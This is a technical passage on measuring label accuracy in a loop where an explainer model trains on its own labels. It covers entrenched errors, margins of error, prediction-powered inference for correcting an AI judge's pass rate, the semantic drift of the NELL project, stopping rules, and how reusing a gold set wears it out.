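Changing a label from "legal text" to "contract clauses" repeats the same mistake, because the new label still names a kind of document instead of a word. Reviewers need a description of each mistake as well as the wrong label, or they will take new wording for a new error.

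In a made-up example, 48 of 400 gold features have wrong labels before the first round, and two loops each reduce that number to 36 after three rounds. Each loop's own score rises.

| | Errors come and go | Errors persist |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired | 24 | 14 |
| Still wrong in the same way | 6 | 33 |
| Wrong in a new way | 18 | 1 |
| Newly broken | 12 | 2 |
| Wrong after three rounds | 36 | 36 |

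Both loops are 91% accurate, but 33 of the original mistakes remain unchanged in one and only six in the other. The main warning sign of entrenchment is a loop score that rises while many of the original mistakes remain unchanged.

Errors that persist across rounds aren't proof of entrenchment, because the loop may never touch the affected features, for instance if they all drop out of preference training. To check for entrenchment, the builder can have the explainer write eight labels for each feature in every round. If a wrong label such as "legal text" goes from five of the eight to all eight, the explainer is becoming more confident in the mistake. If newly mislabeled features also get the label "legal text", the mistake is spreading.

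Some features will change groups by chance because the explainer samples its labels. Running the same explainer twice on the gold set shows how many do.

Training the explainer on its own labels can make it more confident in those particular labels. The gold set misses this effect because the loop never trains on the explainer's labels for gold features. People should therefore also check a fresh sample of the features that the loop has trained on every few rounds.

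### How many features to check

If a share $p$ of $n$ randomly chosen labels is wrong, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 400 features and 12% wrong, this is 3.2 percentage points, so the true error rate is probably between 9% and 15%.

Following the same features from round to round makes changes easier to detect. A drop from 12% to 9% between two separate samples of 400 has a margin of error of 4.2 points, so it could easily be chance. In the loop with persistent errors, only 16 features changed between right and wrong, so the margin of error on the same three-point drop is 1.9 points.

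A sample of 400 features is too small to judge individual families. A family with 2% of all features contributes about eight, and if four of those are wrong, the margin of error is 35 percentage points. Sampling 50 features from that family reduces the margin to 14 points.

The builder then has to weight each family's error rate by its share of all features. Suppose half the labels in the small family are wrong, compared with 11.2% elsewhere. The overall error rate is 0.02 × 50% + 0.98 × 11.2%, or 12%. An unweighted count of errors among 50 features from the family and 350 others would give 16%.

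Finding no errors doesn't mean there are none. If 2% of labels were wrong, 150 random checks would still find no errors about 5% of the time. A clean sample of 150 therefore leaves room for an error rate of about 2%, which is 20,000 wrong labels in a million. (A quick rule is to divide three by the number of checks.)

### Correcting a judge's pass rate

A judge model can check far more labels than people can, but its pass rate may be too high or too low. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects that rate using a small set of human-checked cases.

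Suppose a judge passes 90% of 10,000 labels. On the gold set it passes 91%, while people pass only 80%. The judge is 11 points too generous there, so the corrected estimate for the 10,000 labels is 90% − 11%, or 79%. In symbols, the estimate is

$$\text{judge's average on the large set} + \text{average of (people's verdict} - \text{judge's verdict) on the gold set}$$

The correction removes the judge's average bias, but it doesn't always make the estimate more precise than human checks alone. People pass 320 of the 400 gold labels, and each judge below passes 364.

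| | Lenient judge | Nearly random judge |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels passed | 320 of 320 | 296 of 320 |
| Wrong labels passed | 44 of 80 | 68 of 80 |
| Corrected estimate | 79% ± 3.1 | 79% ± 4.6 |

The human verdicts alone give 80% ± 3.9, so adding the nearly random judge makes the estimate worse. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by adjusting how much weight the judge gets, and its estimates are essentially never worse than those from the human verdicts alone.

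Prediction-powered inference depends on conditions that a training loop can easily break. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) explains that the human-checked cases must be comparable to the rest, and that the model making the predictions must not have been trained on them. The paper calls training on them double-dipping. In a test on housing prices, double-dipping produced confidence intervals that were too narrow. Tuning a judge's prompt until the judge agrees with the human-checked cases is also double-dipping.

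An old correction may also be wrong for a new round. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a different formula, which still works if the share of right labels changes:

$$\text{share of right labels} = \frac{p - f}{s - f}$$

Here $p$ is the judge's pass rate on the new labels, $s$ is the share of right labels it passes, and $f$ is the share of wrong labels it passes. For the lenient judge, $s$ is 100% and $f$ is 55%. If it passes 96% of the labels in the next round, the formula gives 91% as the share that are right, whereas subtracting the old 11 points gives 85%.

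Both figures could be too high, because the formula assumes that $s$ and $f$ stay the same. Mistakes that survive several rounds may be the ones the judge tends to miss. If $f$ has risen to 80%, only 80% of the new labels are right. People therefore need to check the new gold labels every round so that the builder can remeasure the judge's errors. In one example from Lee and colleagues, an interval narrower than ten points required about 200 human-checked cases, no matter how many cases the judge read.

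### NELL, a program that learned from its own beliefs

The Never-Ending Language Learner (NELL), a program from Carnegie Mellon University, began reading the web in January 2010 and trained on what it extracted. *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning* (Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues, 2010) describes its first 67 days. NELL started with 10 to 15 examples for each of 123 categories, such as cities and card games, and 55 relations, such as which team won which trophy. In each round, several components proposed new facts. NELL accepted a fact if one component was more than 90% confident or if several components proposed it. It then retrained the components on all the facts it had accepted, which at that stage it never withdrew.

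After 66 rounds it had about 242,000 beliefs, of which an estimated 74% were correct. People judged 100 beliefs from each third of the run and 25 from each of 14 categories and relations, including these:

| Correct among new beliefs | Rounds 1–22 | Rounds 23–44 | Rounds 45–66 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All beliefs | 90% | 71% | 57% |
| Record labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Cities | 92% | 80% | 96% |
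| Teams and their trophies | 88% | 72% | 44% |
| Card games | 40% | 20% | 0% |

A few categories accounted for most of the errors. In the last third of the run, accuracy averaged 80% across the 14 categories and relations. But NELL added 2,472 card games in that period, a third of all new beliefs in those 14, and none of the 25 that people checked was correct. One was "deposit casino bonuses free online list". When weighted by the number of beliefs, the average was 59%, close to the figure for NELL as a whole.

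NELL found the easy facts first, so part of the overall decline came from later facts being harder rather than from NELL's earlier mistakes. A fixed gold set avoids this problem because its features are equally hard in every round.

NELL's mistakes led to more mistakes, a process called semantic drift. It correctly classified cookies as baked goods. From this it learned to treat "X are enabled in" as a phrase about baked goods, so it proposed "persistent cookies" as a member of the category. A second component, which judged names partly by their endings, assigned high confidence to anything ending in "cookies", so NELL accepted the proposal. The two components used different evidence but made the same mistake. Carnegie Mellon University's *NELL*, an article about the project, describes a domino effect of errors among baked goods after NELL put internet cookies in that category.

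#### What human correction achieved

*Never Ending Learning* (Mitchell, Betteridge and colleagues, 2010) reports that the share of NELL's beliefs that were correct fell from 90% to 71%, then rose to 87% by October after people began correcting them. Starting at round 100, people reviewed the beliefs every ten rounds, spending five minutes on each category or relation. At round 100, three quarters of the 182 categories and relations needed little or no correction. For the other 45, reviewers could quickly delete everything NELL had extracted after a certain round and label some examples of what didn't belong.

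At five minutes for each of 182 categories and relations, a review takes about 15 hours, which is modest for a knowledge base of several hundred thousand beliefs. But the recovery doesn't show that NELL had become better at reading, because deleting wrong beliefs raises the share of correct ones even if the program learns nothing, and there was no uncorrected copy for comparison.

#### Categories that rule each other out

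NELL's designers also specified that some categories exclude each other. A beverage can't be an emotion or a city, so every known beverage became a negative example for those categories. In a ten-round experiment, Mitchell and colleagues compared two extractors that learned separately with extractors that learned under constraints like these. Precision on categories was 41% and 59% for the separate extractors and 90% for the constrained ones. The constraints also required the two extractors to agree and checked that relations linked the right kinds of things, so the improvement can't be attributed to mutual exclusion alone.

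Feature labels can overlap, since one sentence can activate features for both "shall" and contracts. So near misses, such as court rulings without "shall", can serve as negative examples.

#### Six more years

In *Never-Ending Learning* (2018), Mitchell, Cohen and colleagues tested 12 versions of NELL from 2010 to 2016 on the same 31 categories and relations. People judged about 11,000 beliefs, excluding any that had received human feedback. NELL's reading accuracy improved over those years. People had also marked 85,088 beliefs as wrong during its first 802 rounds, or about 2.4 per month for each category or relation.

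Yet some errors persisted while NELL's average accuracy improved. It correctly classified "quarterback" and "first base" as positions in sports, but it also classified phrases ending in "layer", including "cloud layer", as sports positions with high confidence. The paper explains that a program learning on its own "can at best detect only that it is internally consistent", which doesn't make it correct.

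### When to stop or go back

The builder should decide on stopping rules before the first round, while there is no good-looking score to defend. A reasonable set might be:

| Result on the gold set | What to do |
|---|---|
| Repairs clearly outnumber newly broken features, and no family gets worse | Run another round |
| Repairs and newly broken features balance for two rounds | Stop and keep the earlier explainer |
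| A family keeps the same mistake for two rounds while the loop's score rises | Stop training on the explainer's labels for that family |
| A mistake spreads to features that had correct labels | Return to the last explainer from before it spread |

The rules need thresholds that chance won't trigger too often. If five features in a family change, and either direction is equally likely, all five will go from right to wrong one time in 32. With five changes in each of 20 families, at least one family will trigger a false alarm in nearly half of all rounds. Requiring eight changes, all for the worse, reduces the chance for each family to one in 256. Even if eight features changed in all 20 families, a false alarm would occur in about 8% of rounds.

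Rolling back an explainer is harder than rolling back NELL. NELL stored its beliefs separately, so people could delete the recent ones in one category without changing the rest. An explainer stores everything it has learned in one set of weights, so the builder has to return to an earlier explainer, remove the affected family's self-written labels from the training set and retrain. This may undo improvements in other families, and it requires saved copies of earlier explainers and a record of where each label came from.

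Before retraining, someone should find out why the family went wrong. The gold labels could be wrong, so people should recheck them first. If they are correct, testing the features on edited texts can show what they respond to. The builder can then correct the seed labels and give the scorer texts that distinguish the wrong label from the right one. Otherwise, the mistake may return in the next few rounds.

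The builder should test the repair on new features from the same family, because they have already studied the gold features that exposed the problem. If the mistake returns, it makes sense to exclude that family from the loop and have people or an agent like SAGE label its features.

### How repeated use wears out a gold set

A gold set can influence training even if no explainer trains on it. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) explain in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that a held-out set becomes less reliable when its results guide later choices, including the choice of when to stop.

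Suppose a builder tests 20 explainers on 400 gold features and keeps the best. If all 20 are really 88% accurate and their errors are unrelated, the winner will score about 91% on average. Related explainers make many of the same errors, so the score would be less inflated in practice, but the inflation can build up as each winner becomes the starting point for the next round.

The safest remedy is a new gold set every round. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) gives the total number of test cases that this requires over $T$ rounds:

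$$\frac{T\ln(2T/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest acceptable error in any round's estimate, and $\delta$ is the chance of exceeding it. With both at 5%, one round needs about 740 features and ten rounds need about 12,000 in total. At six minutes of human time per feature, as before, the ten rounds take 1,200 hours. The formula covers the worst case, so it gives a larger sample than the ordinary margin of error would.

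Dwork and colleagues instead suggest methods that reveal less, including one that gives the analyst only a yes or no from the held-out set. Ten such answers can influence later choices in at most 1,024 ways, and a bound that covers every possibility needs about 2,100 features in total across the ten rounds. Someone other than the builder would have to hold the gold set and report only whether the latest explainer had passed.

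However, the builder can't learn from a yes or no which family to repair. A practical compromise is to split the human-checked features into two parts. The builder can study one part freely to find and diagnose entrenched mistakes, replacing some of it each round. The builder leaves the other part untouched until training is over, then uses it to calculate the published accuracy figure.
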